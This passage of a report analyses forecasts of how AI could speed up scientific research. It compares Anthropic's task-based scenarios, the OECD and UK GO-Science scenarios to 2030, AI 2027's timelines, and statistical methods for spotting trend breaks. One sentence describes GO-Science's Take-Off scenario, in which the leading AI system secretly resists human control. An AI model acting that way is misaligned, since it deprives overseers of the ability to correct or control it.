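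*AI in Research & Development* (Jones, 2026), a talk for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, compares research to a hallway of closed doors. AI can suggest promising doors far outside any one person's expertise. Google DeepMind's GNoME, for instance, proposed about ten times as many stable materials as researchers already knew. But opening a door is often the start of a research project, and someone still has to find out whether a proposed material is useful.

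### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026), on which Jones was a lead author, applies this approach to real fields. It appeared on 5 November and covers 207,049 research sessions with Claude and the programming tool Claude Code, and a survey of 528 scientists. Its list of tasks comes from *SciNet* (Althoff, 2026), a dataset that divides research in 34 fields into 7,262 tasks and estimates how much time researchers spend on each.

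The first scenario assumes that all researchers use today's AI wherever it can help. AI then takes over 27% to 52% of research time, with a median of 38%. According to the Chinese news report *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告：全球科研产出或拉爆16倍* (新智元, 2026), output rises to 2.02 times its former level in statistics, 1.96 in computer science, 1.41 in chemistry and 1.35 in the arts.

In the second scenario, AI does 75% of non-physical work, and output rises about eightfold in computer science, sevenfold in statistics and sixfold in economics, but only two- to threefold in laboratory and medical fields. In the third, AI does all the non-physical work, and output rises 15- to 16-fold in computational fields and three- to fourfold in biology, chemistry and materials science, where physical work takes up about 40% of research time.

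The arts have the smallest gain in the first scenario and one of the largest in the third. They involve little physical work, but today's AI is relatively poor at the interpretation they need. A forecaster who ranked fields by how much AI helps them now would therefore get the later order badly wrong.

According to 新智元, these scenarios assume that an AI agent costs $30 an hour and a researcher costs $95 an hour. The agent needs 0.2 hours to replace an hour of human work, so it does $95 worth of work for $6, about one-sixteenth of the price. The table compares Anthropic's results with 1/(1 − s) and with two versions of Jones's formula, both of which use θ = −1 and this price for AI.

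| Case | Share of time AI takes over | 1/(1 − s) | AI does this share of every task | AI does some tasks entirely | Anthropic's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's AI, smallest gain | 27% | 1.37 | 1.34 | 1.57 | 1.35 |
| Today's AI, largest gain | 52% | 2.08 | 1.95 | 2.68 | 2.02 |
| Full automation, laboratory fields | about 60% | 2.5 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 3 to 4 |
| Full automation, computational fields | about 100% | no limit | 16 | 16 | 15 to 16 |

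For today's AI, the simple formula is very close. AI mostly does part of each task, so people still spend time on nearly every task and none becomes plentiful. In the laboratory fields under full automation, AI does whole tasks, and the abundance of those tasks partly makes up for the scarcity of experiments. This is why the gain exceeds 2.5 even though AI costs money. In computational fields, almost no human work remains to limit output, so the price of AI limits it instead. Halving that price would double the ceiling to about 32, but would raise the laboratory figure in the table only from 3.3 to 3.9.

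The 16-fold figure leaves out much of what research costs. Another news report, Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), notes that the simulations hold the research budget constant and do not fully count equipment and materials. Jones puts researchers' pay at about two thirds of research spending in the United States and other rich countries. If AI made that part 16 times cheaper and other costs stayed the same, his formula with θ at −1 would give a speed-up of about four. Pure mathematics could still come close to a 16-fold speed-up because it needs little equipment, but computer science might not, since experiments on AI models need expensive chips.

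The gains are also smaller for society than for the fastest fields. Jones describes a "double bottleneck", in which slow tasks hold back each field and slow fields hold back the economy. If an outcome depends equally on two fields, one now 16 times as fast and the other three times as fast, the ordinary average speed-up is 9.5, but the average with θ at −1 is about 5. Charles Jones, who co-wrote "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", and Christopher Tonetti call such slow parts "weak links". In their model of the US economy, automation speeds up growth only gradually because output still depends on the tasks that people do.

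Even a modest speed-up would matter a great deal if it lasted. Benjamin Jones gives the example of productivity growth rising from 1.8% to 2.6% a year. After 150 years, living standards would be roughly 50 times today's, compared with about 15 times at the old rate. But he expects an AI surge to have a larger effect at first than in the long run, because each percentage gain tends to get harder as progress continues.

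None of the three scenarios has a date. About 40% of the surveyed scientists thought AI would be able to carry out whole research projects independently by 2030, and about 64% by 2035, while 16% thought it never would. Radar Digital adds that most respondents worked in the life and health sciences and already knew AI well, so their answers may not represent scientists in general.

### Hours saved and hypotheses waiting

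Google's *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, September 2026) combined 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models, and a survey of over 600 scientists. The surveyed scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI and putting most of that time back into research.

How much saving seven hours a week could raise researchers' output depends on how many hours they spend on research. If they spent a full 40-hour week on it, seven hours would be 17.5% of the total, and the speed-up would be about 1.2. But 박정환's *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of Anthropic's study, reports SciNet estimates that 63.4% of researchers' time goes to other duties, such as teaching and reviewing. That leaves fewer than 15 hours for research. If all seven hours were saved from research,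 the speed-up would be about 1.9.

Anthropic's range of 27% to 52% equals four to eight hours of such a week. The time Google's respondents say they save is therefore near the top of what Anthropic thinks today's AI could save if everyone used it fully. Some of their savings probably come from emails and teaching, and people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them.

The same scientists reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, which is what a bottleneck in testing would produce. Suppose researchers at a laboratory think of ten hypotheses a month and can test only ten. If AI doubles the number of hypotheses, they still test ten, and the backlog grows by ten a month. The extra hypotheses help, because the researchers can pick the best ten out of twenty, but they help much less than doubling the number of tests would.

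Checking AI's work takes time too. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied more than half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. The scientists asked for clarification, checks or changes after about a third of their requests, and more often when a request needed more expertise. Google's respondents also spent substantial time checking AI's output.

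Time spent checking AI's work lowers the effective value of s. If AI does half the work but people need a fifth of the time that half used to take to check it, AI frees only 40% of their time, and output rises 1.67-fold instead of doubling. We can't infer checking time from the follow-up rate, since a request for a small change might take seconds and checking an analysis might take days.

The three studies come from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which sell the tools whose use they measured. The scientists they studied had chosen to use those tools or were likely to be interested in them. Liao and colleagues report that 98% of their survey respondents expect AI to speed up discovery in their field, but all the scientists in that study had signed up for a ChatGPT plan. The findings about backlogs and checking deserve more trust, because a company has little commercial reason to exaggerate them.

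### Problems with counting tasks

A language model wrote much of the SciNet list, which describes research as people do it now. Its creators tested the list against thousands of papers and a library of laboratory protocols, but small errors still matter in the third scenario. If a supposedly computational field turned out to involve 10% physical work, the speed-up from Jones's formula would fall from 16 to about 9.

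A language model also rated how capable AI is at each task by comparing tasks in pairs. Those ratings correlated at 0.78 with how well a task suits reinforcement learning, for example because a computer can check the answer quickly. This fits AI's success in mathematics and programming. But the ratings may reflect the common belief that AI is good at such tasks, so the correlation is weaker evidence than testing AI on the tasks would be.

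The main problem with usage data is that frequent use doesn't mean much progress, since one good idea could be worth more than many tidier charts. Generating ideas accounted for only 4.2% of Claude sessions, even though the surveyed scientists considered it the most important activity for new discoveries. Classification errors are a smaller problem. On a set of artificial transcripts, Anthropic's classifier picked the right task 69% of the time and the right field 83% of the time, and the main correlations hardly changed when the team kept only the sessions classified with high confidence.

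More use of AI doesn't necessarily lead to more finished research either. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) compared researchers who used coding agents with others in the same discipline and at the same career stage. Over six months, the users had started about 10% more empirical projects and posted about 75% more working papers, but there was no evidence that they had submitted more papers to journals. Agents were new, so the users may have needed more time to finish papers, or agents may help less with the final stages. The users may have been more productive to begin with. Anthropic is running a randomised experiment, which should show how much of the difference agents cause.

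Researchers can also change the tasks. Schwartz chose problems to suit Claude and ended up working on forests and genomes, which a list of his old tasks would have missed. AI's share of research can therefore rise without any improvement in AI if researchers choose different questions. Counting the results as extra output risks a measurement break, because the new questions may matter more or less than the old ones.

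New tools can create human work as well as remove it. Jones cites the economist Bronwyn Hall, who observed that computers had radically improved key tasks in particle physics, while people still did a high share of the important tasks. A forecaster in 1950 who subtracted the time spent on calculations from a physicist's week would have missed the work that physicists later found to do with computers.

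Robots might also take over physical work. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can already do three quarters of the physical tasks in US jobs, though mostly in limited settings. But they are cheap enough to compete with people on only 0.3% of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%.

This is itself a trend extrapolation, which the method was meant to replace, and AI could break this trend too by helping engineers design cheaper robots. Laboratories may also automate sooner than the average workplace, because researchers' time is expensive and much laboratory work is repetitive. Ginkgo Bioworks, for example, now lets scientists order experiments from its automated laboratory in plain language. But such services are at an early stage. R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to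 trust them* describes a spring 2026 survey of 300 industry leaders in which 54% saw AI delivering value in regulatory submissions and reporting, but just 1% in the wet laboratory.

### Do institutions set the pace?

A forecaster can use a task model to estimate what AI would make possible if researchers and their institutions adapted fully. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that how quickly AI's effects arrive will depend more on this adaptation than on AI's capabilities. They still call the technology transformative and expect it to keep improving fast. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, much like the pattern in Anthropic's capability scores.

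In science, the institutions include journals, universities, funders and regulators. Anthropic's scenarios leave out the time researchers spend reviewing papers, which would have to grow with the number of papers. Suppose a mathematician spends three hours a week reviewing other people's papers. If everyone produced 16 times as many papers and reviewing worked as it does now, it would take that mathematician 48 hours a week. Either AI would have to do most of the reviewing, or mathematicians would have to leave most papers unreviewed.

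Funding decisions can cause similar delays. If a funder takes nine months to approve a three-year project, the whole process takes 45 months. If AI cuts the research to three months, the research is 12 times as fast, but the whole process takes 12 months and is only 3.75 times as fast. A laboratory could apply for several grants at once, so the delay limits how quickly one result can build on another more than it limits the total number of results.

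Some delays are deliberate. Christian Baber of the Pistoia Alliance, an industry group, told R&D World that drug companies are converging on a rule that a person must review anything a model writes before it goes to a regulator. A better model could make the review quicker, but the review would remain until companies decided to drop the rule.

Jones's model could include reviewing, funding and approval as additional tasks. That would account for how much they slow research today, but not for how soon they might change, which depends on whether the people with authority over them want to change them. Past speeds are a poor guide to how soon that might happen. Regulators approved HIV drugs unusually fast when patients were dying, and biomedical researchers took up AI writing tools within three years because they didn't need anyone's permission.

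The institutional argument is therefore strongest in medicine, where outside bodies control the later steps. It is weakest in AI development, where one company can choose an experiment, run it on its own chips and use the result the same week. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take the possibility of automated AI research seriously but don't assume that it leads to superintelligence.

Mathematics is a good test of the argument because it needs no laboratories and little money. Nee and colleagues' figures imply that submissions per author rose about 14% between the first eight months of 2025 and the same months of 2026. This is far below the doubling that Anthropic considers possible in statistics with today's AI. Many mathematicians had not adopted the best tools, and some of the tools were only weeks old, so the shortfall doesn't prove that institutions were responsible. If the shortfall persists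 after most mathematicians use AI agents every day, a lack of capable AI will be a much less convincing explanation.

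## Published scenarios for AI to 2030

Several other scenarios have dates, unlike Anthropic's three, and enough time has passed to compare some of them with events. The OECD, which advises its mostly rich member countries on policy, and the British government wrote theirs so that officials could test plans against them. *AI 2027* instead tried to predict what would happen.

### Four speeds of progress

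The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four scenarios, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They differ mainly in how fast the most capable AI systems improve. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues used evidence available up to October 2025 and interviewed nine experts in computer science and robotics, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. A wider group of experts reviewed the scenarios.

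To make the paths concrete, they projected METR's time horizons forward. They started from software tasks that take a person 137 minutes, which the best AI completed with a 50% success rate, and assumed that this task length doubles every seven months.

| Path | Assumption about the horizon | Software horizon in mid-2030 | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | Doubles once, then stops | 4 hours | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
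| Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Continues | Doubles every seven months | 24 days | Moore's law |
| Accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | More than a month | Cost of DNA sequencing |

A day here means 24 hours of work, so 24 days is 576 hours, or more than three months in a full-time job.

The paths also differ in what AI does in research. If progress stalls, AI can do some university-level mathematics but struggles with new kinds of problems. If it slows, AI reasons as well as a researcher in fields such as mathematics, but people still define its tasks and review important decisions. If it continues, AI carries out month-long projects on a computer with only general direction. If it accelerates, AI contributes more and more to its own development, though Hobbs and colleagues note that shortages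 of energy, compute or easily found ideas could limit this.

Most of the experts' expectations for 2030 fell between the slowing and continuing paths, but all of the experts thought a wide range of outcomes was plausible. Some took superintelligence by 2030 seriously, while others thought AI would probably take decades to match people. The evidence on AI's usefulness to programmers also conflicted. Trials at three large companies found that coding assistants helped programmers complete tasks 26% faster, while another trial found that AI slowed experienced developers by about 20%, even though they believed it had sped them up. Hobbs and colleagues concluded they could not rule out any of the four paths and gave none of them a probability.

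### Combining several uncertainties

*AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), from Britain's Government Office for Science (GO-Science), uses five "critical uncertainties", which are factors that matter a great deal and are hard to predict. They are how capable AI becomes, who controls it and can use it, how safe it is, how much people use it, and how far countries cooperate.

GO-Science gave each of the five uncertainties two extreme outcomes, which makes 32 combinations. It tested every outcome against every other and removed the combinations that were implausible or contradictory. Thirteen remained, and experts voted for the five that were most varied and informative. GO-Science did this quickly for a summit on AI safety in November 2023 but did not publish the results until April 2025.

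GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026) updated the earlier scenarios. It made job losses a sixth uncertainty, because people can use AI widely without it replacing many workers. It also moved limits on compute and data from the uncertainty about access to the one about capability. The table gives the scores from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The number before each arrow is the score of the closest earlier scenario.

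| 2026 scenario (closest earlier scenario) | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Cooperation | Job losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn (AI Disappoints) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 3 | 4 → 4 | 2 → 1 | 3 → 3 | 1 |
| Open Frontier (AI Wild West) | 3 → 1 | 5 → 5 | 2 → 2 | 3 → 3 | 2 → 2 | 3 |
| Augmented Growth (new) | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Transformation Economy (AI Disrupts the Workforce) | 4 → 3 | 1 → 1 | 5 → 4 | 3 → 5 | 1 → 1 | 4 |
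| Take-Off (Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge) | 5 → 5 | 1 → 2 | 4 → 1 | 5 → 4 | 2 → 1 | 5 |

The biggest change is that Slow Burn describes far more capable systems than AI Disappoints, though both score 1 for capability. In the 2026 set, even a 1 means AI that is substantially better than the AI of June 2026. GO-Science dropped the name AI Disappoints because it no longer thought AI was likely to be a clear disappointment. Small differences in the other scores mean little. For example, Slow Burn's access score is 3 in the scenario itself and 2 in GO-Science's list of changes.

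GO-Science also merged two dangerous scenarios into Take-Off, where the leading AI system secretly resists human control. To balance risks with opportunities, it added Augmented Growth, in which AI mostly helps workers, while allied countries agree on safety standards. GO-Science had left largely favourable futures out of the earlier set because it wanted every scenario to give officials problems to solve.

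In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, AI supports many scientific advances but has limited ability to produce new insights. In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, it contributes important insights in fields such as biotechnology and energy. It also automates a large part of AI research, with diminishing returns as compute and good data run short. In Take-Off, automated AI research leads to rapid self-improvement, and science makes decades of progress in a few years, though clinical trials still hold back new drugs.

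### One detailed story

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tell a single story with two endings. Their stated goal was accuracy. They drew on extrapolated trends, war games and expert feedback, and wrote the story one period at a time so that each followed from the last. They then discarded the draft and started again. In the story, AI takes over all coding at a leading company and develops into superintelligence during 2027.

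The story depends on a multiplier for the speed of AI research, which rises as AI improves. With a multiplier of 5, a company makes as much progress in one month as it would have made in five without AI. In April 2025 the multiplier had to be an assumption. METR later estimated a 1.9-fold speed-up for Anthropic, with about 80% of the acceleration due to AI. This implies a multiplier of about 1.7 in October 2026.

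The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called *AI 2027* a work of fiction. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, he repeats his earlier argument that the future is far more likely to differ from the story than to match it. This is true of any detailed story. If a story contains 20 independent predictions and each has an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is about 1%. But a story can get many details wrong and still be right about the main development, so Marcus's argument is weak evidence about whether AI will automate AI research soon.

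Many readers also took 2027 as the date the team expected, a likely mistake given that the year was in the title. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year, while their median forecasts were somewhat later. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance and spreads the rest thinly over the following decades, 2027 is the most likely year, even though the event will probably happen later.

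### Problems with the timeline model

The team later built a model to forecast when AI will automate coding. Its milestone is an "automated coder", AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. At first the model extrapolated METR's time horizon until it was long enough for an automated coder.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede that this method has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows how long the horizon would have to be, or whether any finite length would be enough. Forecasters also disagree about whether each doubling will be easier than the last, and this can change the forecast enormously. If the next doubling takes D months and each one after it takes a fraction a less time than the one before, then infinitely many doublings take

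D/a months

With D at seven months, the horizon becomes infinite after 70 months if a is 10%, and after 35 months if a is 20%. The current horizon doesn't appear in the formula. A forecaster who assumes that doublings keep speeding up therefore gets a date that depends mostly on a, which is very hard to estimate from a few years of noisy data.

Naam objects to the horizon itself, because METR needs tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, which favours tidy problems over messy ones. He argues that Google's internal data show the same shortfall in real work as OpenAI's. In Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, Malcolm Murray, an author of the International AI Safety Report, says that AI would need many more practical skills for a scenario like *AI 2027* to come true, and that real-world inertia will delay any complete change in society.

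Lifland and colleagues responded to the weaknesses of their method by adding two others. One uses AI companies' revenue. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. They subtract 1 from the uplift, estimate how fast the remainder doubles, and extrapolate. If AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, the remainder is 0.5, and three doublings would make them 2, 3 and then 5 times as fast. Uplift measures what AI does in real work, so this partly answers Naam. But the forecaster still has to assume that the trend continues and decide how much uplift counts as full automation.

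The team has moved its dates both later and earlier. Antena 3 reported in January 2026 that the team expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s and superintelligence around 2034. Marcus took the delay as proof that the timeline had never been sound. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) then brought their forecasts forward in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He cut his estimate of the doubling time to four months because new models had kept to METR's faster recent trend. He also lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at 80% success, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

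The August update moved the dates slightly earlier, and the team updated again after METR's report on Anthropic. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees with the team and puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at under 50%, but "not so far under 50%". His estimate is much closer to the original story than seemed likely in January. A few months of data moved these forecasts by years, which shows how unstable they are.

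### How the scenarios compare with 2026

The OECD's stalling path, published in February 2026, has a four-hour ceiling that Claude Opus 4.5 had already passed in November 2025. Even the accelerating path, starting from 137 minutes in August 2025, would have been below five hours in February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. METR's range for Opus 4.6 is wide, but its low end is also above all four paths.

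All four of the OECD's scenarios for AI to 2030 were too low because they started from the average doubling time since 2019 instead of the shorter one since 2023. The scenarios differed widely for 2030 but barely at all in the first few months, so an old trend could make all of them wrong at once.

The slowing path reaches a time horizon of 48 hours in 2030. Getting there from 12 hours takes two doublings, or less than nine months at METR's post-2023 rate. On that trend, AI would have passed 48 hours in November 2026. METR has too few long tasks to show whether it did.

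Mathematics has also moved faster than in the slower scenarios. In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, AI still has trouble producing new insights in 2030. GO-Science published these scenarios less than a month after an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. In mathematics, at least, AI already does what GO-Science expected of it in Augmented Growth. But progress in the two slow scenarios doesn't slow until after 2028, so a slowdown could still happen, though from a higher level than GO-Science described.

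*AI 2027* has erred in the opposite direction. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that the measures they had predicted were progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, something the scenario placed a year ahead would take about 18 months. They raised the figure to about 75% in July 2026, and judged most of their qualitative predictions to be on pace. They were grading their own work, and the original average depended on how they combined the predictions. It was 65% when they grouped predictions by category and 75% when they counted each one separately.

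If progress had stayed at 65%, the story's leap from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75%, it would happen between August 2027 and the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in compute and staff to slow, which would push these dates back, while AI's help with research would bring them forward.

Several of the most important assumptions are still open, including whether AI will keep speeding up AI research or give it a single boost. GO-Science's middle scenarios assume large-scale automation with diminishing returns, which fits the evidence so far. It is also too early to know whether AI will learn continuously from its work, or whether robots will be able to work in ordinary surroundings by 2030.

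Other assumptions are too vague to check. The OECD scores AI's "metacognition and critical thinking" at 3 out of 5 if progress slows and 4 if it continues, and experts could easily disagree about which score a given model deserves. GO-Science's "major scientific advances" could mean a useful new material or a cure for cancer.

Political events are even harder to match to a single scenario. thezvi's *AI #188* reports that technology leaders signed a "morally binding" safety accord at the White House in autumn 2026, while the White House was cutting off Britain's AI Security Institute. The accord resembles Augmented Growth, but cutting off the institute is closer to Transformation Economy, in which Britain depends on the United States and has little influence over it. OpenAI also withdrew a planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of alignment failures, which could indicate either that AI is dangerous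 or that companies are catching problems in time. GO-Science expects the real future to include elements of every scenario, so almost no combination of events could prove the set wrong.

### Useful scenarios and accurate ones

A scenario can be useful without being accurate. The OECD's stalling scenario has already proved wrong about 2026, but a university could still use it to check whether its plan for a new laboratory works only if AI keeps improving. That check would be useful before signing a 20-year lease, even if the university thinks a stall is unlikely.

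Britain's health department used three of GO-Science's 2026 scenarios. It assumed advanced AI and left out Slow Burn and Open Frontier to concentrate on how the health system would deploy AI, govern it and benefit from it. It then tested the scenarios in interviews with clinicians, regulators and others. GO-Science describes how the department ran the exercise but not which policies changed as a result, so this is good evidence that officials used the scenarios but weak evidence that they made better decisions. Leaving out the slower scenarios was reasonable given the events of 2026, but the department therefore did not test what would happen if AI advanced less than expected.

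*AI 2027* was more useful for checking forecasts because its predictions were specific enough to test. Forecasters can use an estimate that progress is running at 65% or 75% of the expected pace to decide how far to adjust. No similar calculation is possible for Take-Off or Augmented Growth. The story also led people to consider automated AI research well before METR measured a speed-up at Anthropic. However, its influence doesn't show that it was accurate. Marcus argues that American policy came to be based on its timeline, and officials who treated 2027 as a deadline would have had to revise their plans every few months.

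Mowshowitz proposes using forecast dates for superintelligence to test plans. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs AI to stay below superintelligence through 2027, and also bad if it has no fallback for a slower arrival. A research funder could similarly ask whether a five-year programme would still make sense if AI could do most of the work after one year, and whether it could still succeed if AI never reached that point.

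## When to extrapolate and when to use scenarios

A forecaster choosing between extrapolation and scenarios can look at how well each has worked before. Extrapolation is easier to check because anyone with old data can run a hindcast, which applies a method to the data available in a past year and compares the forecast with what happened.

### Hindcasts of technology costs

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) used hindcasts to compare six formulas for forecasting the cost of 62 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and beer, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, gave the best forecasts. A generalised Moore's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, was close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted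 the past well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it from the comparison.

Errors grew quickly as forecasts reached further into the future. Nagy and colleagues used data up to 2009 to forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

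Farmer and Lafond later made 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, for 53 technologies. Each forecast used only the previous five yearly changes. The errors grew with distance much as their random-walk formula predicts, once it allowed for shocks that tend to continue in the same direction for a while. Without that allowance, the formula predicted squared errors only about half as large as the actual ones. Longer histories gave better forecasts, at least up to 16 yearly changes. If structural breaks had been common, including older data would have made the forecasts worse, because those data would often have described a process that no longer existed.

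These results probably make extrapolation look slightly more reliable than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13, such as crude oil and nuclear power, whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record. A forecaster in 1980 could not have known which ones to drop. The forecasts also overlap heavily, so they provide much less independent evidence than the same number of separate forecasts would.

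Wright's law and Moore's law performed alike because production grew exponentially in almost every case, so cumulative production grew at a steady rate. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and the two laws' errors were usually similar in size and direction. Their predictions differ when production growth speeds up or slows down. Suppose each doubling of cumulative production cuts a product's cost by 20%, and cumulative production doubles every three years. Both laws then predict that the cost will fall to 51% of today's after nine years. If cumulative production starts doubling every 18 months, Moore's law still predicts 51%, but Wright's law predicts 26%. Nagy and colleagues had too few such cases to tell which law predicts them better.

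Research trends have the same problem. Research effort grew for decades, so the data can't easily separate the effect of effort from that of time. If AI multiplies effort, extrapolating over calendar time will miss the resulting change in progress. Extrapolating over cumulative research, as in the earlier model of AI software, would include it, but this requires knowing how much human research an hour of AI work replaces, which nobody has measured well in most fields.

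### How often progress has jumped

Hindcasts show the typical error, but a planner may worry more about rare, very large errors. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020, looked for these in 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the energy of particle accelerators. It measured how many years ahead of the past trend each new record was. If a record stood at 600 and had been rising by two a year, reaching 800 five years later would be 100 years of progress in five, or 95 years ahead.

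They found ten events that clearly put at least one trend more than a century ahead of where past progress would have put it. The first nuclear weapons, for example, were about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. Chemical explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half as powerful as TNT to twice as powerful.

Jumps this large occurred in 12 of the 38 trends, at an average rate of about 0.1% per trend per year, so a trend has about a 1% chance of one during a ten-year forecast. The rate for an ordinary trend is probably lower, because AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* found big discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies. It assumes that a third of these would meet AI Impacts' standard, which would be 8% of the technologies, compared with 32% of AI Impacts' trends.

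A jump differs from a growth break because a trend can jump and then continue at its old rate from a higher level. But in *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) found that the rate of progress changed sharply at least once in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. For example, the highest temperature at which any known material conducts electricity without resistance rose by 0.41 degrees a year before a jump in 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Grace describes the pattern as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster who sees a jump should consider faster growth as well as a higher starting point.

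Some jumps in one trend could have been predicted from another. Plane speeds were rising faster than ship speeds, but for years planes couldn't fly far enough to cross the Atlantic without stopping. When one did in 1919, its average speed was about four times that of the fastest liner. A forecaster who followed only crossing times would have had no warning. Grace argues that anyone watching rockets could have predicted the similar jump that came when missiles first reached intercontinental range in 1957.

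None of these samples includes automated research, because they all predate AI systems that could lead research projects. AI Impacts did include two AI trends, in chess and image recognition, and neither jumped by even ten years, but people had done the research behind both. The samples therefore support trusting a trend through ordinary changes such as new instruments, recessions and shifts in fashion, but forecasters can't use them to estimate how often trends continue when AI takes over the research.

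### Noticing a break

A break in a trend can look like noise at first. In the imaginary field described at the start, growth rose from 5% a year to 12%. A forecaster tracking that field might raise an alarm in any year when growth exceeds the old rate by more than a chosen number of standard deviations.

| Alarm threshold | Average time between false alarms | Average wait after the break, 3% noise | Average wait after the break, 15% noise |
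|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 6 years | 1.1 years | 3.5 years |
| 2 standard deviations | 44 years | 1.8 years | 17 years |

With 3% noise, the stricter alarm is clearly better because it avoids most false alarms and adds less than a year of delay. With 15% noise, the forecaster must accept either frequent false alarms or a very long wait. Tests that combine several years of data can do better than this simple alarm, but they involve the same trade-off.

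Averaging growth across fields can reveal a speedup much sooner. If nine fields with independent noise of 15% all speed up in the same year, the noise in their average growth is only 5%, and the stricter alarm takes about four years instead of 17. AI could plausibly affect many fields at once. The gain would be smaller in practice, because fields that share funders and universities also share some of their noise.

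How strict to be depends on the cost of each mistake, which *Bayesian Indicator-Saturated Regression* (2026) builds into a statistical test. Let a be the cost of reporting a false break and b the cost of missing a real one. In the simplest case, the forecaster should report a break when its probability exceeds

a / (a + b)

If missing a break is three times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 25%. Because a gradual change may not have a single clear date, the method can also report a range of dates, with a penalty for each extra period.

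A run of bad forecasts does not always mean that the trend has broken. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (2018) notes that errors can also grow because shocks have become larger, in which case the old model may still be worth keeping. According to *Tests for Forecast Instability and Forecast Failure* (2018), many forecast failures come from fairly short periods of instability, so a test can also miss a real failure if it needs forecasts to stay bad for half the sample.

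### Forecasting after a break

How soon a forecaster should discard the data from before a break depends on the noise and on the size of the change. Suppose that the old rate lasted m years, the new rate has lasted k years, and the yearly noise is K. On average, the new data alone give a better estimate of the slope than all the data together if the change in the growth rate, measured on a log scale, is larger than

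K × √(1/k + 1/m)

In the imaginary field, with 20 years of data at the old rate, one year of new data is enough to justify discarding the old data if the noise is 3%. If the noise is 15%, it takes eight years. Until then, even a forecaster who knows exactly when the break happened would do better to average all the data.

A forecaster can also give old data less weight without dropping them. *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* (2024) reports that, after a sudden break, the best weights are constant within each period but differ between periods. It adds that there seems to be no fully satisfactory way to choose the data, and suggests averaging forecasts that discount the past at different rates. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) instead compares estimates from long and short histories, and drops the long history if the estimates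 differ by more than a set threshold.

Another remedy is to restart the forecast from the latest observation. Many models forecast that a series will return to a normal level. *Forecasting* (2020), a large review of forecasting methods, explains that these models keep predicting a return to the old level after the normal level has changed. The OBR's repeated forecasts of a recovery in British productivity went wrong in a similar way. A random walk restarts automatically because each forecast begins at the latest value.

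Restarting works well if the change lasts. Suppose a field's output jumps by 20% in one year. If the jump is permanent, restarting removes an error of roughly that size from every later forecast. If the jump came from a journal publishing its backlog, restarting adds an error of roughly that size instead. *postshock* (2026) cites research showing that such corrections can reduce bias but make errors more variable. Restarting also doesn't change the slope, so after a growth break each new forecast starts at the right level and then falls behind again.

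Corrections that learn from past errors can fail when past patterns change, just as the original forecast can. In a simulation in *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026), one correction cut the mean squared error by 27% over the whole period, but raised it by 11% after a break that weakened the pattern it relied on.

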